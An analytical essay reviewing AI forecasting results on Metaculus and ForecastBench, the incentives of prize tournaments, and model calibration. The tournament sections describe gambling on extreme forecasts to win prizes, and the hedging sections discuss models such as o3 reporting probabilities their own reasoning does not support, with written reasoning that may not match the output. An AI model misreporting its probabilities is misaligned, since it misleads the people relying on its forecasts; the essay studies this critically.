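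In Q2 2025, the Pros beat the models by a margin that equally good teams would produce by luck about once in 100,000 seasons, according to Metaculus. By spring 2026, the gap had almost closed. Metaculus reports no comparison with the Pros for fall 2025, so it is unclear how suddenly it closed.

Easier questions do not seem to explain the improvement. Nine of the 99 questions in the spring comparison were multiple-choice, down from about a quarter in Q1 2025, which helped the bots. But their score on yes-or-no questions alone rose from −14.8 in Q2 2025 to −2.51 in the spring. If the spring comparison had had the same mix of question types as Q1 2025, the bots' average would still have been only about −1.9.

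The scores on individual questions also became less spread out. The intervals imply a standard deviation of about 42 points in Q2 2025 and 18 in spring 2026. An average near zero could hide large wins and large losses that cancel out, but here the two teams were giving similar forecasts on most questions. (Some of this may be because the spring questions were more predictable, since two forecasters who both say 97% cannot differ by much.)

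### What a score of −1.25 can show

Even if the two teams were equally good, the Pros would finish at least 1.25 points ahead in about one season in four (one-sided p = 0.247). The spring result therefore does not show that the Pros were better.

The result does not show a tie either, because the interval includes anything from a true Pro lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37 points. A Pro lead of 4.87 points is like saying 80% where the bots say 76%, a difference that would matter to a professional forecaster. The interval excludes a gap as large as the average in any earlier season.

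With 99 questions and this much variation, the test has little statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference). A true Pro lead of 1.25 points would produce a significant result only about one time in six. The lead would have to be about 4.5 points for the test to detect it four times in five.

The summer score of −0.26 is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is weaker evidence that the teams are equal because it is less precise. Wilson gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in the spring. The change between seasons could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). The best current estimate is probably a Pro lead of about 1 point, with an interval from a Pro lead of 4.1 to a bot lead of 2.1. This estimate combines the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, and assumes they are independent.

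The spring results look much better for the Pros when measured by the share of questions they won. They did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, a share that would come up less than 1% of the time if each question were a coin flip. But a forecaster can win most questions without being more accurate. Suppose the Pros say 95% and the bots 90% about a series of events that each have a 93% chance of happening. The Pros win 93% of the questions by 5.4 points each and lose the others by 69, so they are ahead by only about 0.2 points on average. Metaculus similarly found that many of the bots' wins in the spring were by larger margins than the Pros'.

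### Why individual Pros still beat individual bots

Metaculus also ranked forecasters individually on the 99 shared questions. Nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. The best bot, GreeneiBot2, came tenth, and the remaining Pro came twelfth. In Q1 2025, all ten Pros had finished above every bot.

The Pros shared their forecasts and arguments as they worked, which may explain why they took nine places at the top even though the teams were nearly equal. A Pro who has seen nine colleagues' forecasts can already use much of the information that a team median would add, whereas a bot gets no such information from its rivals. Combining forecasts should therefore help the bots more. GreeneiBot2's forecasts alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, about three points worse than the median of the ten bots' forecasts. Because the Pros shared information, their nine places at the top are not nine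 independent pieces of evidence.

The ranking is also based on total points, which penalizes good bots that leave questions unanswered. GreeneiBot2 answered 94 questions and averaged 20.49 points, while the ninth-placed Pro answered 98 and averaged 20.57. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.16, a higher average than six of the Pros had, but it answered only 71 questions and the interval around its average runs from 11 to 35.

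In the summer, only four Pros finished above every bot. Wilson also scored a team of all 274 bots from that season. That team got −12.08, far worse than the team of ten and about as far behind the Pros as the best bots were in 2024. So only a small group of bots, most with elaborate scaffolds, come close to matching the Pros, and a typical entry is still clearly worse.

### The parity claim on ForecastBench

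The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a similar claim in July 2026, based on one-sided tests of whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a superforecaster lead at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time.

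As with the Pros, failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. All four p-values are below 0.5, so each comparison leans slightly toward the superforecasters, but the comparisons are far from independent because they share one human baseline.

In April 2026, according to Good Judgment, the superforecasters scored 80.3 on the Brier Index for market questions and the best AI system scored 75.8. These correspond to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, so the AI system's error was about 50% larger. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions, the first named system to do so.

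On dataset questions, AI systems had matched the superforecasters by May, and 17 submissions ranked above them on the preliminary leaderboard in July. Good Judgment had seen four Google DeepMind models rank above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March, but three of them dropped below as more questions resolved. A lead shared by 17 submissions is harder to dismiss, though all of them would benefit if interest rates were easy to forecast that month.

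Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the institute is comparing models that keep improving with a human baseline that has not been updated since July 2024. An old baseline is not necessarily biased, since superforecasters may not have changed much in two years, except by using AI tools. The bigger problem is how the institute connects 2024 scores to 2026 scores. It scores dataset and market questions separately, but its formula assumes that one forecaster's advantage over another is the same on every subject within the dataset questions. Suppose a new model beats an older one by 0.03 on interest rates and not at all on riots, which are both subjects of dataset questions. If most of the 2026 dataset questions are about interest rates, the new model's dataset score includes nearly the whole 0.03, as if it would also have had that advantage on the 2024 questions about riots.

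Good Judgment also objects to the question mix. The institute regards market questions as the better test of judgment because they often concern novel, one-off events. Yet its examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment calls these dataset questions "in market clothing." This is a fair criticism of the category, but no database contained the goals before the players scored them, so a forecaster still had to estimate something uncertain. (The prices that models see on these questions are a more serious problem, and Good Judgment complains about those too.)

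The complaint that the superforecasters did not work in teams seems justified, since randomized research from the Good Judgment Project found that teams beat individuals. The superforecasters also updated their forecasts little, and only about eight of them forecast each question, whereas Good Judgment typically assigns at least 16 to a client's question. Superforecasters working under better conditions would probably have set a higher baseline.

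However, the Metaculus comparison avoids most of these problems. The Pros answer new questions each season and discuss them as a team. Good Judgment itself praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark current and cited the Pros' large lead over the bots. That lead has since fallen to about a point in the spring and summer results, so ForecastBench's old baseline is unlikely to be the only reason models seem to match good human forecasters.

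Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. An AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and its written reasoning relied on market prices. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s, and the Fed did cut. These results suggest a possible weakness in one system, but the Fed has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so there are few decisions to test. The test was also a backtest, although it had controls to prevent leakage.

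The Forecasting Research Institute itself acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping intervals are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new superforecaster round and new dataset questions for fall 2026 but has not yet published the results. Good Judgment expects a round with the same design to provide only a newer baseline that would also become outdated. If both groups answered the same questions, the round would at least allow a direct comparison instead of a chain of indirect ones.

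### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on the main site. In the first quarter of 2025, Metaculus's best bot came 25th in a field of more than 600. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot from the startup Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. AI systems came first, second and fifth in the summer cup, which ended on September 5, 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. This was the first time an AI system had won.

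Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat entries from four startups that had raised over $15 million between them.

First place in a cup is weak evidence of skill, because there are only about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so the winner is nearly always lucky as well as good. Several AI systems near the top are better evidence. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places on August 20, two weeks before the end. De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has an interest in the subject. But he has changed his mind since a year earlier, when he wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

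The Cup is in some respects a weaker test of judgment than the Pro comparison. Its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Points also depend on how long a forecast stays close to the truth, so updating quickly earns more points, and a bot can check the news every hour. In early 2025, entrants could also see the crowd forecast after the first few days, which helped anyone willing to follow it.

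All these results are for ordinary questions about what will happen. A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another occurs, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) describes a Forecasting Research Institute test from about a year earlier, in which models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told the blog they thought models had improved since then but were still worse than top superforecasters. Conditional questions matter for the credence question because someone with a credence about a crash should usually also have some idea of what would change it.

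### Accurate numbers without credences

The best bots matched the Pros on two seasons of questions, so their probabilities must carry information about future events. That was hard to say of GPT-4's probabilities in 2023. However, these probabilities are not necessarily anyone's degrees of belief.

If a question about April's average gasoline price opens on April 10, a short program could produce a good forecast by looking up the prices for the first nine days and assuming that the rest of the month will be similar. Another program could forecast riots in the Philippines by counting how often past monthly totals exceeded the average. A third could copy the price from a prediction market. Nobody would attribute credences to any of these programs.

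Betting gives some evidence that AI systems do more than copy the market price, because a copied price provides no basis for betting against the market. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, bets on the prediction market Kalshi when its AI system's forecast differs from the price. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio had grown by 6% since June. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But a 6% gain over one summer could easily be luck, and the $1.94 million result is not typical, since it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

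The range of questions is better evidence of a more general ability. The gasoline program cannot forecast whether Anthropic will keep its Pentagon label, while a single language model can answer both questions and give reasons for each forecast. No single lookup or formula could explain that record. However, a bot could use a different shortcut for each question and get the same accuracy score as if it had weighed the evidence every time.

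## Do tournament rewards favor honest probabilities?

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they believe. But tournament entrants may care more about finishing first or winning prize money, and reporting a different probability can help them do that.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple case in which two people forecast one event and the better score wins the only prize. Dana thinks the event has an 80% chance and expects her rival to say 90%. If she says 80%, she wins only if the event does not happen, but if she says 95%, she wins whenever it does. By her own estimate, exaggerating raises her chance of winning from 20% to 80%, even though it worsens her expected Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.18.

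### The hidden coin

A tournament's hundreds of questions do not necessarily make this problem average out, as Paleka and colleagues show with a toy example. Before the contest, someone secretly flips a fair coin. Every flip in the contest then has a 2/3 chance of heads if the hidden coin landed heads, and a 1/3 chance if it landed tails. Three forecasters must give a probability of heads for every flip before seeing any of them. One always says 2/3, which amounts to betting that the hidden coin landed heads. Another always says 1/3. The third has no idea how the hidden coin landed and honestly says 1/2.

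If the hidden coin landed heads, the forecaster who says 2/3 has an expected log score per flip of

(2/3) ln(2/3) + (1/3) ln(1/3) = −0.637.

If it landed tails, the same forecaster expects

(1/3) ln(2/3) + (2/3) ln(1/3) = −0.868.

| Forecast | Hidden coin heads | Hidden coin tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2/3 | −0.637 | −0.868 | −0.752 |
| Always 1/3 | −0.868 | −0.637 | −0.752 |
| Always 1/2 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

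The honest forecaster has the best expected score but rarely wins. The forecaster who says 2/3 comes first if more than 58.5% of the flips land heads, and the one who says 1/3 comes first if fewer than 41.5% do. The honest forecaster wins only if the share of heads falls between those figures, which happens about 14% of the time with 10 flips, 4% with 100 and well under 1% with 300. Adding flips lowers the honest forecaster's chance of winning because the share of heads tends to get closer to 2/3 or 1/3.

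In a real tournament, the hidden coin could be any event that affects many questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting 2025 politics and economics in September 2024, before the US presidential election. An honest forecaster would estimate each probability under both possible winners and average them. A forecaster who wanted to finish first would pick a winner and answer every question as if that result were certain.

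A calibration check on one season would not reveal this. If the hidden coin lands heads, the gambler who said 2/3 is perfectly calibrated, while events the honest forecaster put at 50% happen 67% of the time.

### Exaggeration, luck and lotteries

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analyzed forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own score. They found that such a forecaster should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 1, which can make a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident. Someone who knows how much the forecasters exaggerate can correct for it and recover their credences. This correction does not work for the hidden-coin gamble, because a forecaster with the same credence could just as well have said 1/3 as 2/3.

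When questions are independent, the incentive to distort forecasts shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a contest with five numeric questions, in which one forecaster knew the true probability distributions and faced 30 rivals. That forecaster finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting one forecast, and 17.3% when distorting two. The figures for distortion are the best results from many settings, so they probably overstate the gain a little. With about ten questions or more, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

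High-variance forecasts can also win when no one is gambling on purpose. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 contestants answering 100 yes-or-no questions. The best contestant always gave the true probability, the worst missed it by about 30 percentage points, up or down at random, and the others' errors were spread evenly in between. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best contestants never won.

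The best contestants all gave nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same score. Less skilled contestants made moderate errors, and a few were lucky enough to err mostly in the direction of what happened. If every event has a true probability of 50%, a perfect forecaster's squared errors add up to exactly 25 over 100 questions. Someone who answers 40% or 60% at random has an expected total of 26 but about a 15% chance of scoring below 25, so in a large field, somebody usually beats the perfect forecaster.

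The paradox depends on some forecasters being nearly perfect. When Aldous assumed that even the best contestants miss by 15 points, better forecasters won more often than worse ones, though still less reliably than you might expect. He also assumed that contestants' errors are independent. Bots that call the same few models and read the same news probably make similar errors, which would leave fewer lucky outliers.

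Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a single winner and no randomness can always make an honest report strictly better than every dishonest one. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest report must do as well as the honest one.

Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters, forecaster i wins with probability

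1/n + (1/n) × [R(i) − average R of the others],

where R can be 1 minus the squared error. If Dana reports her 80%, she expects a 50.5% chance of winning. If she says 95%, it falls to 49.4%. The drawback is that nobody's chance can exceed 2/n. Metaculus had 111 outside bots competing for $50,000 in spring 2026, so under this lottery the best of them would have had at most a 1.8% chance of winning.

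A variant holds one lottery per question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, it almost always picks the most accurate forecaster. But honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if news about one event would not change a forecaster's probabilities for the others, and a hidden coin violates that condition. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) require only approximate honesty in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*. They show that standard online learning algorithms can then select a nearly optimal forecaster, and that the number of events needed grows only logarithmically with the number of forecasters.

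### Metaculus's prize formula

Metaculus divides its prize pool among many entrants, which weakens the incentive to gamble for first place. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, each share is proportional to the square of the entrant's total peer score T, and entrants with negative totals get nothing:

share(i) = T(i)² / sum of T(j)² over all entrants with positive totals.

Metaculus doesn't pay prizes below $50 and redistributes that money to higher scorers. If the same minimum applies in MiniBench, where the pool is $1,000, a bot would need at least a 5% share to be paid.

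In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain explains for Metaculus that prizes proportional to T itself would have been too small to reward excellence. When Metaculus applied the squared formula to past tournaments, the best forecaster got 21% of the pool on average and the top ten got 73%. In the fourth quarter of 2024, Metaculus paid the winning bot $9,658 and the runner-up $4,477. If it used this formula, the winner's total score was only about 1.47 times the runner-up's.

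Sylvain announced the formula in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* and advised forecasters to "always predict your honest belief" to maximize their total score. This advice is correct for the total score, but the prize money depends on the square of that score. If a total has mean M and variance V, its expected square is M² + V. Honesty gives the highest M, but a gamble can raise V by more than it lowers M². Treating negative totals as zero also helps gamblers, because a very negative total reduces their prize no more than a slightly negative one.

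The size of this effect depends on how the questions are related. Suppose a bot averages 10 peer points per question with a standard deviation of 40. V makes up about 35% of its expected squared total over 30 independent questions, but only 5% over the 297 questions scored in spring 2026, because M² grows with the square of the number of questions while V grows in proportion to the number. The FAQ's description of the formula as "essentially proper" for a large number of independent questions is therefore right. If one hidden event affects all the questions, V also grows with the square, and the gambler's advantage doesn't shrink as questions are added.

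Under this formula, the honest forecaster in the coin example would average +5.9 peer points per flip, against −2.9 for each gambler, but would still win the least money. Over many flips, whichever gambler guessed right would take about 86% of the pool and the honest forecaster about 14%, so each gambler would average 43%.

A good bot in a real tournament has more to lose by gambling. Suppose a hidden event as strong as the coin affects some of the season's questions. On each of them, gambling gains 5.7 points if the guess is right and loses 17.4 if it is wrong. If we ignore other luck and the effect on rivals' shares, a bot that averages 10 points per question would profit from gambling only if the event affected more than 73% of the questions. For a bot that averages 2 points, the threshold is 15%. The formula therefore gives mediocre bots a much stronger incentive to gamble than it gives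 good ones. Metaculus reduces the incentive for both by giving less weight to related questions.

### Who responds to the prize?

A bot's builder knows about the prize, and human contestants have shaped their forecasts to win. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, to predict college basketball games. Witkowski and colleagues report that he modeled both the games and his competitors' submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing his answers to maximize his chance of winning.

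A bot builder could do something similar with a few lines of code that push every forecast toward 0 or 1. The submitted forecasts would then not be honest probabilities, even if the model's own were. Metaculus's rules make some gambles harder. Each user may enter only one prize-eligible bot, whereas someone who entered both coin gamblers would be sure of about 86% of the pool. In 2024, Metaculus told builders that updating a bot to do well on open or upcoming questions counts as having a human in the loop, which the rules forbid, so a builder who expected a war could not tell the bot to assume one. According to Metaculus's *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, open questions have shown no crowd forecast since the bot tournaments began, so builders have to guess what other entrants will forecast. But a builder who was far behind could still make the bot's forecasts more extreme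 in mid-season.

Most of the methods that successful builders report using reduce variance. Metaculus found that most winning builders average several forecasts, calibrate the result and cap extreme values. Capping can also be consistent with honest forecasting, because the score depends on the recorded answer and organizers sometimes record the wrong one. If 1% of answers are wrong, a forecaster who is certain that an event will happen should give a recorded Yes a probability of 99%. Paleka and colleagues calculate that if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a fraction e of answers are wrong, a forecaster who otherwise reports the true probability gets the best log score by keeping forecasts at least 2e/(1 + 2e) away from 0 and 1. With 1% errors, forecasts should stay between about 2% and 98%.

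The model usually has less information about the tournament than the builder does. Metaculus's standard prompt does not mention scores, prizes or rivals. A builder could add that the forecast will get a Brier score, which would give the model a reason to report honest probabilities, if it responds to such reasons at all. Telling it that only first place counts would give it a reason to exaggerate. But a model that sees one question at a time, with no memory of the others, would find the hidden-coin gamble hard to carry out, because it would have to choose the same side independently every time. It could still do so by accident if its training left it overconfident about who would win an election, and its forecasts would then have the same variance as a deliberate gambler's.

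Training on a scoring rule can change a model's forecasts even if the model is never told about scores. If the developer rewards each forecast with a proper score, training favors the forecast with the best expected score, regardless of how other forecasters do. Competition can return when the developer chooses which model to keep. If a company trains twenty versions and keeps the one that did best on last year's questions, it will tend to pick a version that happened to favor the actual outcomes of that year's big events. The top performer is therefore probably worse than its score suggests, which Paleka and colleagues call a winner's curse.

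It is uncertain how often bots gamble in practice. Paleka and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether language model forecasters bet consistently on hidden events, since the models were not very consistent in general. Repeated success is modest evidence against gambling, because a bot that bet each season on one event would often finish low. The bot MWG finished second in both the third and fourth quarters of 2024, and histerio came third and then fifth. GreeneiBot2 came third in the fourth quarter of 2024 and was the best bot against the Pros in spring 2026.

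Using results from several seasons also protects against luck better than using separate questions within one season. A single war could make a bot lucky both on the questions Metaculus uses to pick its bot team and on the questions shared with the Pros. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several periods with different forecast dates, so that any one election is still undecided in only one of them.

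Metaculus's fixed-prompt model leaderboard largely avoids these incentives, because it pays no prizes and no bot builder can change a model's answer before it is scored. Luck still affects which model ranks first, but prize money would not explain forecasts that were consistently too close to 50% or too far from it.

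## Do models hedge toward 50%?

Alur and colleagues, who built the AIA Forecaster, think models do hedge toward 50%. In their account, a model often forecasts 60% for an event with a true chance of 85%, and stops at 95% when the outcome is certain, to allow for something unexpected. A model that does this reports a probability its own evidence doesn't support, even though it has no prize to gain by misreporting.

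### Hedging and honest uncertainty

Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to each of 100 events. The model is calibrated if 70 of them happen and underconfident if 85 do. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.85 for 70% and 1.73 for 85%, so a calibrated forecast in the second case would have had log-odds about 2.05 times as large as the model's.

If a model gives 100 events a 70% chance each and 85 happen, luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If 70% were the right probability for each event, the number that happened would typically differ from 70 by about 4.6, and a gap of 15 is more than three times that. A result of 75 would be almost no evidence of hedging, because luck often produces a gap of 5.

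A reliability diagram repeats this check at every level of confidence. The researcher sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, then plots the share of events that happened in each bin against the bin's average forecast. A calibrated forecaster's points lie along the diagonal. An underconfident forecaster's points form a steeper line, because events given a 30% chance happen less often than that and events given a 70% chance happen more often. An overconfident forecaster's points form a line flatter than the diagonal.

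The slope of that line, measured in log-odds, condenses the diagram into one number. The researcher fits

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the forecast and P is the chance that the event happens. A slope b above 1 means that the forecasts were underconfident, and a slope below 1 means that they were overconfident. The term a picks up a general lean toward Yes or No.

Many papers report expected calibration error, which is the average gap between forecast probability and observed frequency across bins of forecasts. It has no sign, so a forecaster whose probabilities are always too close to 50% can get the same error as one whose probabilities are always too extreme. Chance also keeps the error above zero, even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

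### The swimming record

Alur and colleagues reproduce a trace from OpenAI's o3, which is the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. The question, dated July 21, 2024, was whether César Cielo would still hold the world record in the 50-meter freestyle on August 20. The record had stood for 14 years, so o3 estimated a 0.13% chance per week that someone would break it. It then noted that swimmers peak for major meets, that the Olympic pool in Paris was about to open for training, and that Wikipedia, which the question relied on, might contain an error. Finally, o3 lowered its probability from 98% to 97% "to hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns."

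o3 reached 98% in its reasoning but reported 97%. This looks like hedging, because the only reasons in the trace for going below 99% are unknowns that o3 seems to have counted twice, once in reaching 98% and again in reporting 97%.

A more charitable reading is that 97% was o3's actual credence, which it reached by adjusting 98% for possible mistakes in its own analysis. If there was a 2% chance that the analysis was worthless, in which case the best guess was 50%, then the forecast should drop from 98% to 97%. The analysis did leave out the Olympic 50-meter race itself, which took place before the question closed. In the trace, o3 mentions only training, a time trial and a relay.

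These readings are hard to tell apart, partly because a model's written reasoning may not match how it produced the number. In a second trace, o3 forecast whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. It gave the historical rate as roughly 61%, started from 62% and lowered that to 60%, citing the Federal Reserve and thin summer trading. It then described 60% as slightly above the historical rate, when it was slightly below. Because o3 gave reasons related to bonds for lowering its forecast, whether or not they were sound, this trace is weaker evidence of hedging than the swimming trace.

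Both adjustments are also small. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.12 would turn 97% back into 98%, and multiplying them by 1.21 would turn 60% back into 62%. Reversing the example Alur and colleagues give, in which 85% becomes 60%, would take a multiplier of 4.3.

### Superforecasters look timid too

The AIA Forecaster's final answers on past ForecastBench questions got the best Brier score when their log odds were multiplied by 2.27, which turns 70% into 87%. Last-minute shifts toward 50% like those in the two traces could account for only a small part of that correction.

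However, Alur and colleagues also calculated the best multiplier for superforecasters, and it was 1.72, which turns 70% into 81%. Chatbot training can't explain why superforecasters hedge, so only the difference between the two multipliers could be peculiar to the AI system. That difference would turn 70% into only about 75%.

The questions may have made everyone look underconfident. If unusually few outcomes that summer were surprising, both people and models would have done better with forecasts further from 50%. Combining forecasts is another likely cause, because it tends to pull them toward 50% even if nobody hedged. Each superforecaster figure is the median of several people's forecasts, and the AI system combines ten runs. The slope of 2.27 therefore describes a whole system on one set of questions, and o3's own slope could be much lower.

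### Overconfidence on Kalshi questions

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) found the opposite problem on a different set of questions. Nel gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that closed in October and November 2025. The models had no search tool and saw only the question and its description. Nel instructed them to be calibrated and to give a Yes or No answer, along with their confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was Yes.

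| Model | Average confidence | Answers that were right | Wrong when more than 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 32.4% |

All five models were more confident than accurate. But some of Nel's other figures exaggerate the problem. GPT-5.2 answered No 231 times, yet 299 of its 300 numbers were above 50%. It evidently stated its confidence in its own answer, so when it meant that No was 95% likely, the calculation treated this as a 95% forecast of Yes. Its reported calibration error of 0.395, the worst of the five, is mostly a product of this misunderstanding. If the numbers are confidence in the chosen answer, Nel's error rates at different confidence levels imply a calibration error of roughly 0.15. DeepSeek,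 Kimi and Qwen seem to have misread the instruction on some questions too. (The table avoids the problem, because "95% confident" means the same thing there whichever side the model chose.)

When read correctly, GPT-5.2's numbers show that it was about 15 points too confident on average. They give much less support than Nel thought to the conclusion that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, which Nel drew from GPT-5.2's result.

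Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have followed the instruction, so we can fit a slope to its published bins. The slope is about 0.5, which indicates strong overconfidence. Of the 20 events it put above 90%, 14 happened, and so did 7 of the 36 it put below 10%. Claude's calibration error was 0.12. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster giving the same forecasts would have an error of about 0.06.

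The models did much better on Prophet Arena, which uses questions from the same exchange. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) scored live forecasts on 1,367 events, and the models saw current market prices along with the news. Calibration errors for the five highlighted models ranged from 0.041 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.067 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.069 for the market.

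The best-calibrated of the 23 models tested was o3, the model in the swimming trace. In this setting, it often gave forecasts below 10% or above 90%, and these were almost always right. But the setting made such forecasts easier, because a single event, such as a championship, can include dozens of yes-or-no markets, one for each contender, and putting a hopeless contender at 1% takes little judgment. A model could also get good calibration partly from the market prices. And because the calibration error has no sign, it can't show whether the small errors that remained came from forecasts that were too close to 50% or too extreme.

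*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes BLF, a forecasting agent that searches the web and keeps a running summary of the evidence along with a probability. Murphy tested it on 400 past questions from ForecastBench, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the underlying model. Platt scaling, which can move forecasts away from 50% or toward it, brought no statistically clear improvement overall. A separate method of combining runs, which could only leave the forecasts unchanged or pull them toward 50%, left them unchanged. These results suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro neither hedged heavily nor was wildly overconfident on these questions. In preliminary tests with another model, Kimi K2.5, scaling helped a little, and it helped more when the agent had no market price to start from. Whether a model's forecasts need correcting seems to depend on the model and the information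 it is given.

### Does missing information make models hedge?

A forecaster who lacks information should stay closer to 50%, or to the usual rate for that kind of event. Such forecasts reflect honest uncertainty and can still be perfectly calibrated, like those of the program that always assigns 33%.

The Kalshi results suggest that models don't adjust their confidence enough for missing information. For example, a model might be 80% confident in its answers whether or not it has read the news. If it is right 90% of the time with the news, it appears to hedge, and correcting its forecasts means multiplying their log-odds by 1.6. If it is right 65% of the time without the news, it appears overconfident, and the multiplier is 0.45. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on whether they gave it the news. People show a similar pattern, which psychologists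 call the hard-easy effect. They tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

This would explain why Nel's models, which had no news, were overconfident, while the AIA Forecaster, which searches extensively, was underconfident. But it is only a guess, because the two tests also used different models, questions and ways of combining answers. Yang and colleagues ran a closer comparison, giving models news, market prices, both or neither. The models were most accurate with both and least accurate with neither, but accuracy alone can't show whether they became underconfident or overconfident with less information. Fitting a slope to each of the four conditions would test the explanation directly.

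### Human feedback, prompts and the status quo

Alur and colleagues say that hedging likely comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers they prefer. A model that learns to sound careful in conversation might also give probabilities closer to 50%. Nel attributes overconfidence to the same training, arguing that people prefer answers that sound sure. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested in these papers. Since this training could explain both timid and bold forecasts, finding either kind is weak evidence that the training caused it. A proper test would give one model the same questions and the same news before and after this stage of training, then compare the slopes.

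A prompt that warns against overconfidence could make an otherwise calibrated model hedge, and a researcher can check this by deleting the warning. Nel's results show only that asking for calibration isn't enough to get it, because Nel didn't test a prompt without the request. Yang and colleagues varied the prompt and the way they obtained probabilities on a subset of 100 events, and found that calibration stayed stable for most models. This is evidence against wording having a large effect in general, though a particular warning could still have one.

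Questions that mostly resolve to the status quo can also make a model appear to hedge. Tournament questions often ask whether something will change by a deadline, and usually it doesn't. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, only 18.8% of the questions asking whether an event would occur before a given date resolved Yes in Metaculus's bot tournament for the first quarter of 2025. A model that gave 30% on all of them would look as though it needed a multiplier of 1.73. But it might instead be overestimating change, in which case its 70% forecasts would also be too high, whereas a hedging model's would be too low. So the fitted equation needs the term a as well as the slope, and a researcher should check both ends of the reliability diagram before concluding that a model hedges.

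Sometimes the scaffold causes the apparent hedging. BLF limits Gemini's forecasts to between 2% and 98%, or between 5% and 95% if a run reaches its time limit. Murphy also reports a case in which Kimi K2.5, working without the running summary, submitted a forecast in only 6.2% of its attempts on market questions. The software recorded the failures as 50%, which would look like extreme hedging to anyone who saw only the recorded forecasts.

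### Training on outcomes

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training can change a model's calibration. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on 10,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and later added 100,000 questions generated by software. For each question, the model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative of its Brier score.

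On 1,265 later questions, the calibration error fell from 0.089 before training to 0.054 with one training method and 0.062 with another that combined seven runs. The error was 0.093 for OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, and 0.043 for Polymarket's prices. With this many questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an error of about 0.03 by chance, so training removed a good part of the avoidable error.

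The Brier score also improved, from 0.215 to 0.192 with the better-calibrated method. Better calibration probably accounts for less than half of that gain. If the gaps between forecast and frequency were about the same size in every bin, it would have improved the score by only about 0.005, and the rest would have come mainly from better distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Turtel and colleagues' calibration errors are also unsigned, so they don't show whether the original model hedged.

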